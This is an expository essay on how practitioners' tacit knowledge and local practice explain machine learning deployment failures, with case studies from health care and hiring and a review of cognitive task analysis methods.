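# Practitioners' tacit knowledge and the failure of machine learning deployments

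## What practitioners know that is not written down

Tacit knowledge is what people know and use in their work but have not put into words, whether or not they could. The idea comes from philosophy. It matters to machine learning because many systems that scored well in tests failed when deployed in health care, child protection and other established fields. A common explanation is that the builders did not know how practitioners in these fields, such as nurses, radiologists and child protection workers, actually do their work.

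Medical percussion is a small example of such work. A doctor lays one hand flat on a patient's chest and taps its middle finger with a finger of the other hand. The tap sounds hollow over healthy lung and dull over fluid, and the doctor feels the difference as well as hearing it. A textbook can explain this, but students have to practise beside a teacher to learn to hear when a note is slightly too dull and to judge how much that should count next to a fever or an X-ray. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, included percussion among the skills that support his claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell."

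### Knowing how, and being able to tell

Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, offered an explanation of why people find it hard to put what they know into words. A cyclist relies on many small muscular adjustments while attending to the road. He knows them only through their result, and concentrating on them spoils the ride. Recognition works the same way. Claus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about. Polanyi granted that such knowledge need not stay hidden, since motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill. But the performer had the skill before anyone did the study, and a learner who has drilled every fragment still has to find the knack of combining them.

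In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player may memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position in front of him. Another maxim about when to use the first ones would not help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle thought it possible in principle to state why a skilled person succeeds, but he argued that the statement does not pass on the skill.

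Some philosophers now reject Ryle's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim, so long as the person grasps the fact in a practical manner. Their view depends heavily on that last condition, which critics call obscure. The dispute changes little for someone writing a manual, since both camps accept that a person can watch a swimmer, believe the instructor's "that is how you could do it", and still be unable to swim.

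The sociologist Harry Collins classified tacit knowledge by what keeps it tacit. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes relational tacit knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. Collins had studied scientists learning to build a new kind of laser, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of this sort, though they still needed contact with people who had it. On a hospital ward, everyone might know that night staff enter a whole round of observations at the end of the shift, so that the recorded times are wrong, but not think to mention it.

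Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as the skill in the doctor's tapping finger. Collins believes that science could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and he sees no foreseeable way to spell it out. In his example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A child protection worker makes a similar judgment when deciding whether an untidy home has become a neglectful one. Most jobs mix all of these kinds, and Collins objected when a reviewer treated the master craftsman as an example of only one.

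Collins mainly distinguishes what somebody could explain in principle from what nobody can foreseeably explain. For people who build systems, it is more useful to separate out what a practitioner could say this week if asked. Here, "unrecorded knowledge" means what practitioners could state but no document or dataset holds. The late entries on the ward are an example, and a builder can learn about them in one conversation. The finger and the baker's tolerance are hard to put into words, at least for the person who has them, so a builder has to watch the work, collect examples or leave the decision with the practitioner.

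It is hard to know beforehand whether a piece of tacit knowledge can be put into words. Collins notes that all tacit knowledge looks and feels alike to the person who lacks it. It can also feel alike to the person who has it. It was easy to call some intensive care nurses' early recognition of infection "intuition" until researchers asked about particular cases.

A serious objection to the term "tacit knowledge" is that people use it too loosely for it to explain anything. Gourlay found writers disagreeing about whether individuals or groups hold it, how people acquire it, what it does and whether anyone can make it explicit. *Appealing to Tacit Knowledge and Axiology to Enhance Medical Practice*, a review of medical articles, drew seven characteristics from the definitions it collected, among them "unconscious", "not systematized" and "pragmatic". Collins admits that his own earlier writing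 ran his three kinds together. Because the term can cover a reflex, a secret or a social norm, it will fit almost any failure after the event. Separating the kinds answers only part of the objection, by resolving some of the disagreement about whether tacit knowledge can become explicit, which comes from people talking about different things. Anyone who blames a failure on missing tacit knowledge still ought to be able to name what staff knew and the system lacked.

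### Work as prescribed and work as done

In the 1980s two anthropologists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Lucy Suchman and Julian Orr, studied how people get from written instructions to finished work. Orr had joined in 1979 to provide technical support for two machines in development, and by 1984, according to Books in Progress, he was studying the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. Xerox had the technicians dress as office workers and carry their tools in a briefcase. But Orr and the Xerox engineer Crowfoot report that, officially, a technician needed only to know how to read and to use hand tools, since the service documentation directed everything else.

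That documentation took the technician through each fault step by step. The publisher's description of *Talking about Machines*, Orr's book from the study, presents the real job as continuous, highly skilled improvisation among technician, customer and machine. Talk was central to it. Technicians told one another about machines they had fixed, and this helped them fix others. So they could put a good part of what they knew into words, and constantly did so in conversation, but it never went into the manual.

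Suchman's argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) explains why a longer manual would not have closed the gap. She contrasts two views of action. In the first, common in cognitive science at the time, people form a plan that prescribes what they do, at any level of detail. In the second, people act by responding to their circumstances, and plans are derived from that activity. Someone given the instruction "make sure the paper path is clear" still has to decide what counts as clear on this machine today. Further instructions about what counts as clear would also need interpreting, which is Ryle's regress again. Suchman had made a related complaint in 1983, that designers of office software "tend to ignore the actual work involved in accomplishing those tasks" (quoted in AcaWiki's *Office procedure as practical action*).

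Local practice is how people do the work at one site, including the exceptions, workarounds and division of labour. It also includes details such as the lighting in the rooms where nurses at some Thai eye clinics photographed patients' retinas. Studies like Orr's are good evidence that local practice departs from the written procedure, but they do not measure how often the departure is an improvement, and some workarounds are just bad habits.

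### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

Builders of AI ran into this difficulty well before machine learning became common. Expert systems were programs that reasoned from rules, most of which came from specialists. Mycin, a well-known one, diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. A typical rule was roughly that if a patient had evidence of bacterial meningitis and was an alcoholic, the treatment should cover a certain group of bacteria. Knowledge engineers, often graduate students, sat with specialists and turned their explanations into rules. This took so long and left out so much that people in the field began to speak of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

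Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, wrote that the method assumes that the knowledge exists, that the builders can find an expert who has it, and that the expert can articulate it. In their own work on chip design, they could not strictly justify these assumptions. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that the encoded knowledge also often lacked any statement of its limits. A physician usually has some sense of when a case is strange enough to call a colleague, but someone has to write such a check into a rule base. Systems that did well on ordinary cases could fail abruptly on slightly unusual ones, which people in the field called falling off the knowledge cliff.

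Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories, thought the trouble came partly from their idea of knowledge. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy, summarises her criticism. The engineers regarded knowledge as something straightforward that experts have and novices lack. They looked for it in one person's head and paid little attention to the knowledge held in the surrounding organisation. They relied on interviews and did not watch the expert at work, so they could not see where the expert's account differed from the practice. They often treated a single expert as representative of a whole field.

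Roy objects that Forsythe picked a narrow group. Other AI researchers had written openly about what any formal representation leaves out, and people who write if-then rules all day may come to think of knowledge that way. This plausibly explains where the blind spot came from, but the method is still flawed, because an interview with one expert misses the same things whatever the interviewer believes. Roy also mentions that users resisted many of these systems even when they performed very well technically.

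### Models, labels and how to read a score

Machine learning seemed to offer a way around the bottleneck, because nobody has to state any rules. To train a predictive model, builders collect past cases, such as the records of patients admitted over five years. Each case has inputs (age, temperature, blood results) and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The builders then test the model on cases they had set aside. A model trained this way can pick up patterns that no practitioner could describe, so it can sometimes capture tacit knowledge.

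A model can learn tacit knowledge only if that knowledge leaves a trace in the data. If a nurse's unease about a patient never reaches the record, training cannot recover it. The label may also differ from what practitioners care about, as when "infection" means that someone entered a billing code for infection. Preparing the data also takes know-how. *Unlocking the Tacit Knowledge of Data Work in Machine Learning* (2023) reports interviews with 19 machine learning practitioners and concludes that data depend on their context and cannot be separated from the people who work on them.

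Three measures appear in nearly every report on such models. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop a serious infection. The model scores each patient, and a nurse gets an alert when a score is above a threshold the hospital sets.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 850 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 140, or about 29%. A nurse who answers seven alerts will find about two infections.

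AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Pairing each of the 50 infected patients with each of the 950 others gives 47,500 pairs. If the infected patient has the higher score in 42,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

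The same high AUROC can go with very different daily work for staff. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold, so that the model flags 300 patients and catches 47 of the 50. Sensitivity rises to 94%, positive predictive value drops to about 16%, and the AUROC stays at 0.90 because no score has changed. Or suppose a second hospital installs the model with the original threshold, and only 10 in every 1,000 of its patients develop the infection. If the model catches the same share of cases and raises false alarms at the same rate, it will flag 8 true cases and about 104 false ones, so only one alert in fourteen will be real. This is one reason for local validation, the practice of measuring a system's performance on the site's own cases.

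None of these figures will show label leakage, the model's use of inputs that already reveal the outcome. Suppose doctors had suspected infection in 30 of the 40 correctly flagged patients and started antibiotics, and the model used those prescriptions as inputs. The table would look the same, but the staff would learn something new from only 10 of the correct alerts.

### How an AI agent differs

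A predictive model produces a score, and a practitioner decides what to do about it. A decision against the system's recommendation is called an override. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a database, under limited supervision. For example, an agent arranging a patient's discharge might read the notes, book transport and write to the family doctor. A local exception could apply at any of those steps, and there may be no practitioner present to point it out unless the agent passes the decision to a person (deferral).

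Agents can take instructions in ordinary language. A skill file contains instructions and examples for an agent on how one organisation does a recurring task. People can add unrecorded knowledge to it directly, without thousands of past cases. But this brings back the old assumption Stefik and Conway identified, that somebody has the knowledge and can put it into words.

That person must also be willing. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own line of work, such as handling a private complaint about a manager. A language model then drew up a skill from their work, including their written reasoning and their conversations with simulated coworkers. The professionals were less willing to authorise its reuse by AI systems than by other people, and those asked about AI reuse expected to lose more control over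 their expertise. Participants who agreed to AI reuse shared their conversations less often than their finished work or their reasoning, partly because they doubted that an AI system would read the context correctly. The sample was small and the coworkers were not real, but Orr's technicians also passed on much of what their manual lacked in conversation.

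## How to tell whether missing practice knowledge caused a failure

When a machine learning project fails, builders often say that it lacked context. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions*, experienced builders report seeing strong teams fail repeatedly because they missed a simple fact about the business. Hall (2026), in *Why Great Models (Still) Fail*, goes further and holds that great models rarely fail because of poor algorithms. Her main example, a model of which customers will leave, is invented. Three narrower questions can test such a broad diagnosis in a particular case:

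1. Did people on site know the relevant fact before launch?
2. Was the fact absent from the data and from the specification (the description of what the system should do)?
3. Would acting on it have changed the result?

If the answer to all three is yes, missing practice knowledge was a cause, though perhaps not the only one.

After a failure, many people remember having seen it coming, so emails and minutes from before the launch are better evidence of what staff knew than later interviews. Staff may have known the missing fact without realising that it mattered to the model. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, business colleagues often have no idea which information would help a data team. Investigators can also check whether the fact was written down elsewhere. If it is in a public guideline, it was never tacit, and the builders failed to look it up. The best way to test whether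 the fact would have changed the result is to rerun the model with it included.

### Evidence for other causes

One sign of a coding or data error is that a model gives different scores for the same patients depending on how their data reached it. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used this idea to test a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that predicts which inpatients will catch the bowel infection *Clostridioides difficile*. Its AUROC was 0.778 on records from 2019–20 and 0.767 when it ran live in 2020–21. The pandemic could have caused the drop, but so could a change in data source. The earlier figure came from a research database that received its records after a day to a week of processing, while the live model used current-stay data less than eight hours old. Once the 2020–21 records had also reached the research database, the team scored the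 same year from both sources. Any difference between those two results had to come from the data pipeline, and the team traced most of the drop to it. The drop was small and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the study is more useful for its method than for its finding.

Even a data error can result from local practice. The eight-hour limit matches the length of a nursing shift, which is the longest that staff may take to enter non-urgent information. Care teams may also backdate vital signs.

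When the population changes, the system meets kinds of case that were rare in its training data. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) looks at the kinds of case that the old and new settings share. If the model still does well on those but badly on unfamiliar ones, the population is the likely cause. If it does worse on the shared ones, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, as it might where staff work differently. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a fall in performance among several simultaneous changes, assigning each its average contribution across the possible combinations of changes. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) identifies suspect variables, and a human expert then has to verify which are root causes.

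For banks' credit-risk models, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes first ruling out changes in the population, then attributing any remaining decline to the model itself. That remaining decline could easily include the effects of a change in practice. All four methods also work only when measured performance has fallen, and a serious gap in knowledge may not cause a fall.

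Weak testing is enough to explain a failure if someone who knew nothing about the work could have found the problem with a simple measurement on local cases. Weak testing and missing knowledge often occur together, in which case the missing knowledge explains why the system was wrong and the weak testing explains why nobody found out in time. If incentives were the problem, there may be a record that somebody raised the relevant fact and a manager with a sales target went ahead anyway, which means the organisation had the knowledge but did not use it.

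Staff resistance is a plausible cause of failure when a system does well on the site's own cases and its output reaches the right person in time, but it still goes unused. Overrides help to test this. If staff were right in most of the cases where they overrode the system, they probably had knowledge the system lacked.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. Another program, trained on the same kind of data, produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma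 lowers the risk of dying.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the team asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and get care sooner, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients, often sending them straight to intensive care. This care works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that classified them as low-risk might have recommended sending them home.

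The doctors knew how hospitals treated asthmatics, although nobody had mentioned it. The 46 inputs in one of the datasets cover medical history, examination, laboratory results and X-rays, but leave out the care that followed. The fact was also easy to act on in a readable model. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and changing its weight on asthma was enough to correct it. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes. A better accuracy test would not have helped, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients and the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate, as label leakage can in a sepsis model.

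The asthma case was a near miss because the project never used the neural network on patients. Caruana and colleagues say the team could have fixed the asthma problem but worried about similar patterns it could not see. Two decades later, they trained a readable model on data from 14,199 patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. The model also exposed a habit of recording heart rate as zero when it was normal or nobody had measured it, which applied to 91% of patients.

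Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices would want to keep the asthma pattern in the model, because asthmatics do die less often under current care. The pattern was dangerous only when used to decide who should receive that care.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments and coloured the options green, orange or red. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, traced these recommendations to a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Watson also searched the medical literature, but only for studies to show beside the recommendation. Reporters watched three of the doctors choose colours for patients whose bladder cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, where there was very little evidence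 to guide them. Watson therefore contained a good deal of expert judgment, but relying on one hospital for it was a problem. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the system.

Choi, Chung and colleagues compared Watson with a Korean hospital's specialist team on 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer (*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, 2019). Watson's first choice matched the team's in 27 cases. In 19 of the other 38, the team preferred S-1, a drug in routine use in Korea, as treatment after surgery. In 11 more, the two chose different drugs for a type of metastatic cancer, and the national insurer did not cover the combinations Watson proposed. Three patients refused a drug the insurance would not pay for, three wanted to join a clinical trial, and two disagreements came from the patient's medical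 history.

*Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), came close to an experiment on the test's third question. Watson's recommendations matched the treatment given to 73.3% of 165 lung cancer patients in Beijing. In 28 cases the doctors had used one of two drugs that China had approved and the United States had not. When the researchers replaced these with similar drugs that Watson did offer, agreement rose to 90.3%, so the two missing drugs accounted for nearly two thirds of the disagreement.

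Local doctors knew these facts and Watson lacked them, but they were hardly tacit, since drug approvals, insurance rules and national guidelines are written down. The Beijing doctors were more likely using tacit knowledge when they gave some patients aged around 80 one drug instead of the recommended two. The patients' fitness scores looked good, but the doctors thought their organs were too weak for the full treatment.

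Local practice was not necessarily better where it differed from Watson's advice. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, mentions two studies of colorectal cancer in which patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice lived longer. Advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival, which could explain the result.

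Adding local knowledge would not have made Watson useful everywhere either. A Thai hospital put its own treatments into the system, and its doctors saw little point in hearing their own guidance repeated. At a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson almost every time, according to a manager whose company owns most of the hospital. IBM had also sold the system without any independent trial, during 21 consecutive quarters of falling revenue, and Scientific American describes the company as in a rush. A year later Fortune (2018) relayed another STAT report of unsafe recommendations, which it attributed to training on hypothetical cases. No patients were harmed, and IBM disputed the account. Missing knowledge of local practice explains much of the disagreement abroad, but weak testing and commercial pressure better explain why hospitals were the ones to discover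 it.

### A changed blood test in Toronto

CHARTwatch warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that a patient on the general medicine ward may die or need intensive care. One of its inputs was troponin, a protein that appears in the blood when the heart is damaged. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) explain in *From compute to care* that they first ran the system silently, on live data but without alerting staff. During those months the hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test, and the team rescaled the values to suit the model. The AUROC was 0.79 in the silent test and 0.76 after launch.

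Somebody in the hospital obviously knew about the new test, which older records could not have shown. How much harm it would have done is unknown, because the team corrected the problem before launch and reported no result for the uncorrected version. A hospital can also simply announce a planned change of laboratory method. The case fits better as a data error that the team had time to fix because it tested silently first.

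The same project provides a little evidence that practitioners' knowledge does not always matter. Early versions of CHARTwatch used nurses' notes, one place where a nurse's worry about a patient might appear. The team removed the notes and the medication data because the database connections were unreliable. Performance did not suffer, though a different model might have made better use of this information.

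### Eleven challenges and their causes

Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, offer a wider set of terms for what goes wrong once a system is in use. They first studied an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a model to help prevent falls among older people. Their fieldwork included over 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews. They then reviewed 22 studies that followed deployments over time, and held five workshops in which 15 practitioners discussed when each challenge arises.

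Reinmund and colleagues object to two common explanations. The first is that designers have too simple a picture of the work. The second, which they take from the computer scientist Mark Ackerman, is that designers may understand the work well but cannot make software flexible enough for it. They argue that each explanation leaves out what the other covers, and that neither accounts for what users do after launch. In their account, problems can start from decisions by people with authority over the design, from technical limits, or from staff improvising. For example, managers may set the prediction target early to save money in the long term, regardless of which decisions front-line staff need to make.

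This objection matters for the three questions because a designer may have known the fact but had no technical means of using it. Staff may also discover a problem only by working with the tool, in which case no interview before launch would have found it.

Reinmund and colleagues do not sort their eleven challenges by whether tacit knowledge is involved, but their examples make a rough sorting possible.

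| Stage | Challenge | Example | Is tacit knowledge involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | The Toronto hospital changes its troponin test | Sometimes, if the cause is an unwritten recording habit |
| Gathering data | Poor environmental conditions | Staff photograph eyes in rooms that are too bright | Yes, staff know their rooms |
| Gathering data | Data restrictions | An Indian health programme wants to reach people excluded by caste without recording caste | No, the obstacle is ethical |
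| Interpreting output | Hidden predictors | Practitioners use visual cues that the tool never receives | Yes |
| Interpreting output | Mismatched objectives | Child protection workers look at immediate danger, while the tool predicts long-term risk | Sometimes, though managers may have chosen the target knowingly |
| Interpreting output | Decision point disconnect | Overworked nurses cannot print the tool's reports for doctors | Sometimes, though knowing this does not free up any time |
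| Starting action | Insufficient causal information | Staff try to choose care services from inputs that only help to predict | No, the model cannot answer the question |
| Starting action | Value conflicts | Colleagues dispute a clinician's right to dissent | No, they disagree about values |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | A sepsis tool makes face-to-face conversations unnecessary | Yes, staff know what the conversations were for |
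| Several stages | Limited understanding | Radiologists cannot tell why the tool disagrees with them | No, practitioners lack knowledge of the tool |
| Several stages | Additional labour | Care workers have to collect and enter data | Sometimes, if nobody asked staff how long it would take |

Tacit knowledge is clearly involved in three of the eleven challenges and possibly in another four. We can't infer from this how many failures it causes, because Reinmund and colleagues do not count how often each challenge occurs. They also leave out problems that arise during training, so their framework does not cover the pneumonia model.

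## Studying the work before building

The doctors in the pneumonia project could explain the asthma pattern, but the team only thought to ask them after seeing it in a readable rule. To find such facts before building a model, a team has to study the work. Psychologists do this with a set of methods called cognitive task analysis, which records the steps a worker performs, as ordinary task analysis does, and also what the worker notices, expects and decides while performing them.

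Machine learning teams often consult experts without learning much of their tacit knowledge. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on building machine learning systems that mention experts or expertise. The publications often did not define expertise, and teams tended to use experts for textbook knowledge, for instance by having them label data. A team can learn a lot about tumours by having a radiologist mark them on a thousand scans, but it will not learn who reads the radiologist's reports.

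### Reading, watching and asking

Reading comes before interviews, because experts have little time to spare. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls a study of aerial photograph interpreters in which the researchers analysed the basic concepts before starting the interviews. Asking an expert "What is limestone?" would have made no sense. But documents leave a lot out. One weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the buildings in the city centre she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman doubts that any formal procedure would include such a rule, yet the forecaster could state it as soon as somebody asked.

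Next, the team visits the site. In *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, Baxter, Monk and colleagues describe visiting a neonatal intensive care unit in Leeds that was to get FLORENCE, an expert system that suggests ventilator settings for premature babies. An earlier system had fallen out of use there, partly because staff had to copy readings into it by hand. On their first visits the researchers noticed how often alarms sounded. Most had harmless causes, such as a baby moving, and staff checked the displays and the baby before reacting. During one ward round the staff agreed to ignore a baby's odd blood pressure readings, because every other sign suggested the pressure was normal. FLORENCE did not use blood pressure, but any system that takes readings straight from a monitor can end up using ones that staff have agreed to ignore.

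Observation does not depend on people's accounts of how they work, but it is slow, and the observer sees only the cases that happen to come in. Much of the work is also invisible, so someone watching a nurse silence an alarm cannot see how she knew it was false.

The simplest remedy is to ask the practitioner, either on the spot or a few minutes later. Hoffman's question lists work well for this. They cover what information she used, where she got it, and what she did with it. The questions interrupt the work, so they have to wait during an emergency.

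Talking to people in different jobs also helps. Baxter and colleagues interviewed eight staff for about an hour each, including a trainee nurse, a consultant and a ward clerk. They learned that a nurse with a difficult decision would normally go to a junior doctor, who might go to a registrar and finally to a consultant. Staff wrote down the decisions from the morning round but passed on the plans only by word of mouth. Nurses usually wrote up their own record at the end of the shift, but did so straight away after events such as a resuscitation. Anyone training a model on those records would want to know all this.

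### The critical decision method

Experience matters most in hard cases, and an observer may wait weeks to see one. The critical decision method avoids that wait with a structured interview about a past hard case. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on psychologist Gary Klein's website, he and two colleagues developed the method in 1988 during a US Army project on fireground commanders.

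The interviewer takes the practitioner through the same event several times. They first choose an unusual incident that called for her judgment. She tells the story, and the interviewer turns it into a timeline, which she corrects. At each point on the timeline, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she thought was happening, and what she expected next. Finally, the interviewer asks what someone with less experience would have missed or done differently, because experts take much for granted and picturing a beginner helps them notice it.

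In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported using this method with the neonatal intensive care nurses whose early recognition of infection had been attributed to intuition. The nurses described concrete cues, such as changes in a baby's colour and activity. More than a third of the cues were missing from the medical literature of the time.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) applied the method to necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20–40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs look much like those of an immature digestive system. The study covered 14 nurses with at least five years in neonatal intensive care, nominated as experts by their managers, and five with one to three years. Each interview began with a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease,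 then moved on to cases in which she had suspected it wrongly or had missed it. Other teams should also ask about mistakes, because nurses who describe only their successes will not reveal how often a cue misleads them.

Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without saying which came early, but the experienced nurses knew the order. When they saw one or two early signs, such as a swelling belly, they looked for others. If two or more appeared together with signs of infection, they usually told a doctor or the charge nurse, so that someone could stop the feeds and examine the baby. If the abdomen was hard or discoloured, they got a doctor immediately. They also interpreted each sign in light of that baby's history. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a synthesis of studies that used the method, similarly describes nurses looking for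 patterns of faint cues and repeatedly comparing the patient's present state with the previous one.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced and the newer nurses. She thinks this is because even the newer ones had worked as nurses for at least two years, but with only five of them, it is hard to tell whether she is right. The study also does not establish that the nurses' rules are accurate. Militello says all the early signs are likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay. Someone would have to count how often each combination of signs preceded the disease before a hospital built an alert on it.

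The 19 interviews took roughly 30 to 40 hours of nurses' time, and the researchers then transcribed and coded them. That is little work compared with what a failed deployment wastes, but the method is hard to scale. Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists for *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* and struggled to keep the technique consistent across a large team of interviewers. Their interviews followed simulated emergencies, so the participants' memories were at least fresh.

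### Using the findings in a design

Baxter and colleagues based their requirements for FLORENCE on what they had seen in Leeds. Because readings could be false, FLORENCE could prompt staff to do the unit's own equipment checks before following its advice. Most existing alarms cleared without any action, but a FLORENCE alarm would normally require someone's judgment, so it had to be rare and sound different. The system should explain its advice and record staff's reasons for overriding it. New procedures also had to ensure that staff with advice on a screen would still call for expert help when they needed it. None of these requirements changes the system's medical rules. The researchers set them out before deployment, so they had no evidence yet that staff would accept the resulting system.

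A team building a predictive model can begin by checking which of the practitioners' cues are in the data. If the unit records belly measurements, the change since the previous day can become an input. "Look of the infant", one of the cues Militello's nurses mentioned, probably isn't recorded. The team can add a field for it or leave that judgment to the nurses, but either way it should tell them which cues the model doesn't use.

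Copying practitioners' reasoning into the structure of a model is risky. In one study, a two-stage sepsis model for newborns, designed to mirror how clinicians think, caught fewer cases than a single model with a similar false alarm rate.

Sometimes the best use of the findings is to build something smaller. VU Amsterdam's *Practical tips for AI development* describes a complex candidate-matching algorithm that failed because it did not suit the way recruiters worked. A simpler tool, which pointed out candidates the recruiters had overlooked, succeeded.

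### What people leave out or get wrong

Interviews about the past depend on memory. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health agency AHRQ to the older method that Klein's group built on, calls their reliability questionable. It also warns that people may not want to take part if someone might scrutinise their performance.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), in *Hiring Algorithms*, observed recruitment at a European multinational, where managers who could not explain why they rejected a candidate cited a lack of "culture fit". One manager admitted to colleagues that he had ruled out a candidate as soon as the man walked in, because of how the man walked and spoke. An interviewer who had only asked this manager why he rejected people might have recorded "culture fit" as expert knowledge.

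Some practitioners know what they do but give the official version. Hoffman mentions process engineers who bend the rules to get their jobs done, and they have good reason not to tell a stranger from head office. Militello's interviewers promised confidentiality, which helps. Watching the work first also helps, because the interviewer can then ask the practitioner about something they have both seen.

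Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran point out in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* that experts may deliberately withhold or obscure what they know if they think developers want to codify it, because they fear losing power or their jobs. This fear is sometimes justified, and no interview technique will remove it. The most a team can do is be honest about what the tool is for, and managers have to be willing to make commitments about jobs.

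### Getting experts' time

All these methods depend on practitioners agreeing to meet the developers. Narayanan and colleagues followed AI developers for four years at a large fashion company they call Weave. The developers reported to the chief operating officer and had no authority to make people in other departments meet with them. Appealing to an expert's manager tends to backfire, because the expert sees it as unfair.

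The developers tried the same approach on two projects. In the first, they built a tool to help distribute about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. The head of supply chain explained the process, and the developers found a group of employees, the allocators, whose job was almost entirely to decide which products each store got. The allocators were clearly responsible for these decisions and all made them in much the same way. The developers kept going back to them, understood the work better each time, and produced a tool that the company used widely.

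The second project was a tool for scheduling shop staff, so that stores would sell more for each dollar of payroll. The developers struggled to work out even whom to ask. Store managers cared mainly about sales, and scheduling was one of their many tasks. They scheduled staff in different ways, and it was unclear who was in charge. The developers went back and forth between groups that gave them conflicting information. After about two and a half years, senior management told the developers to stop.

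Narayanan and colleagues blame the way the company had divided up the work. The developers' interviewing was probably not at fault, because they had already succeeded with the same techniques. The study compares only two projects at one company, however, and poor access may not be the whole explanation. If every store schedules its staff differently, a single scheduling tool is harder to build even with full cooperation.

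A team can ask early on who makes the decision, whether it is a main part of their job, and whether everyone makes it in roughly the same way. If nobody can say, the team should probably start with one store or one ward. It also makes sense for the project's sponsor to agree with the experts' department on their hours before work begins. Outside contractors may need this agreement even more. *Interdisciplinary Teams*, teaching material from Carnegie Mellon University, describes contracted data scientists who struggle to reach their customer's experts and have no say in what data the customer collects.

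### What comes out only when people use the system

The multinational that van den Broek and colleagues studied had more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 trainee positions. It bought a tool that used computer games to assess applicants' traits and scored them by comparison with the company's top performers. The researchers observed for 726 hours over seven months and held 50 interviews, far more fieldwork than most development teams could do.

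A pilot of the tool gave the company a reason to doubt its own experts. Assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, but the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. However, the comparison included only about 40 top performers.

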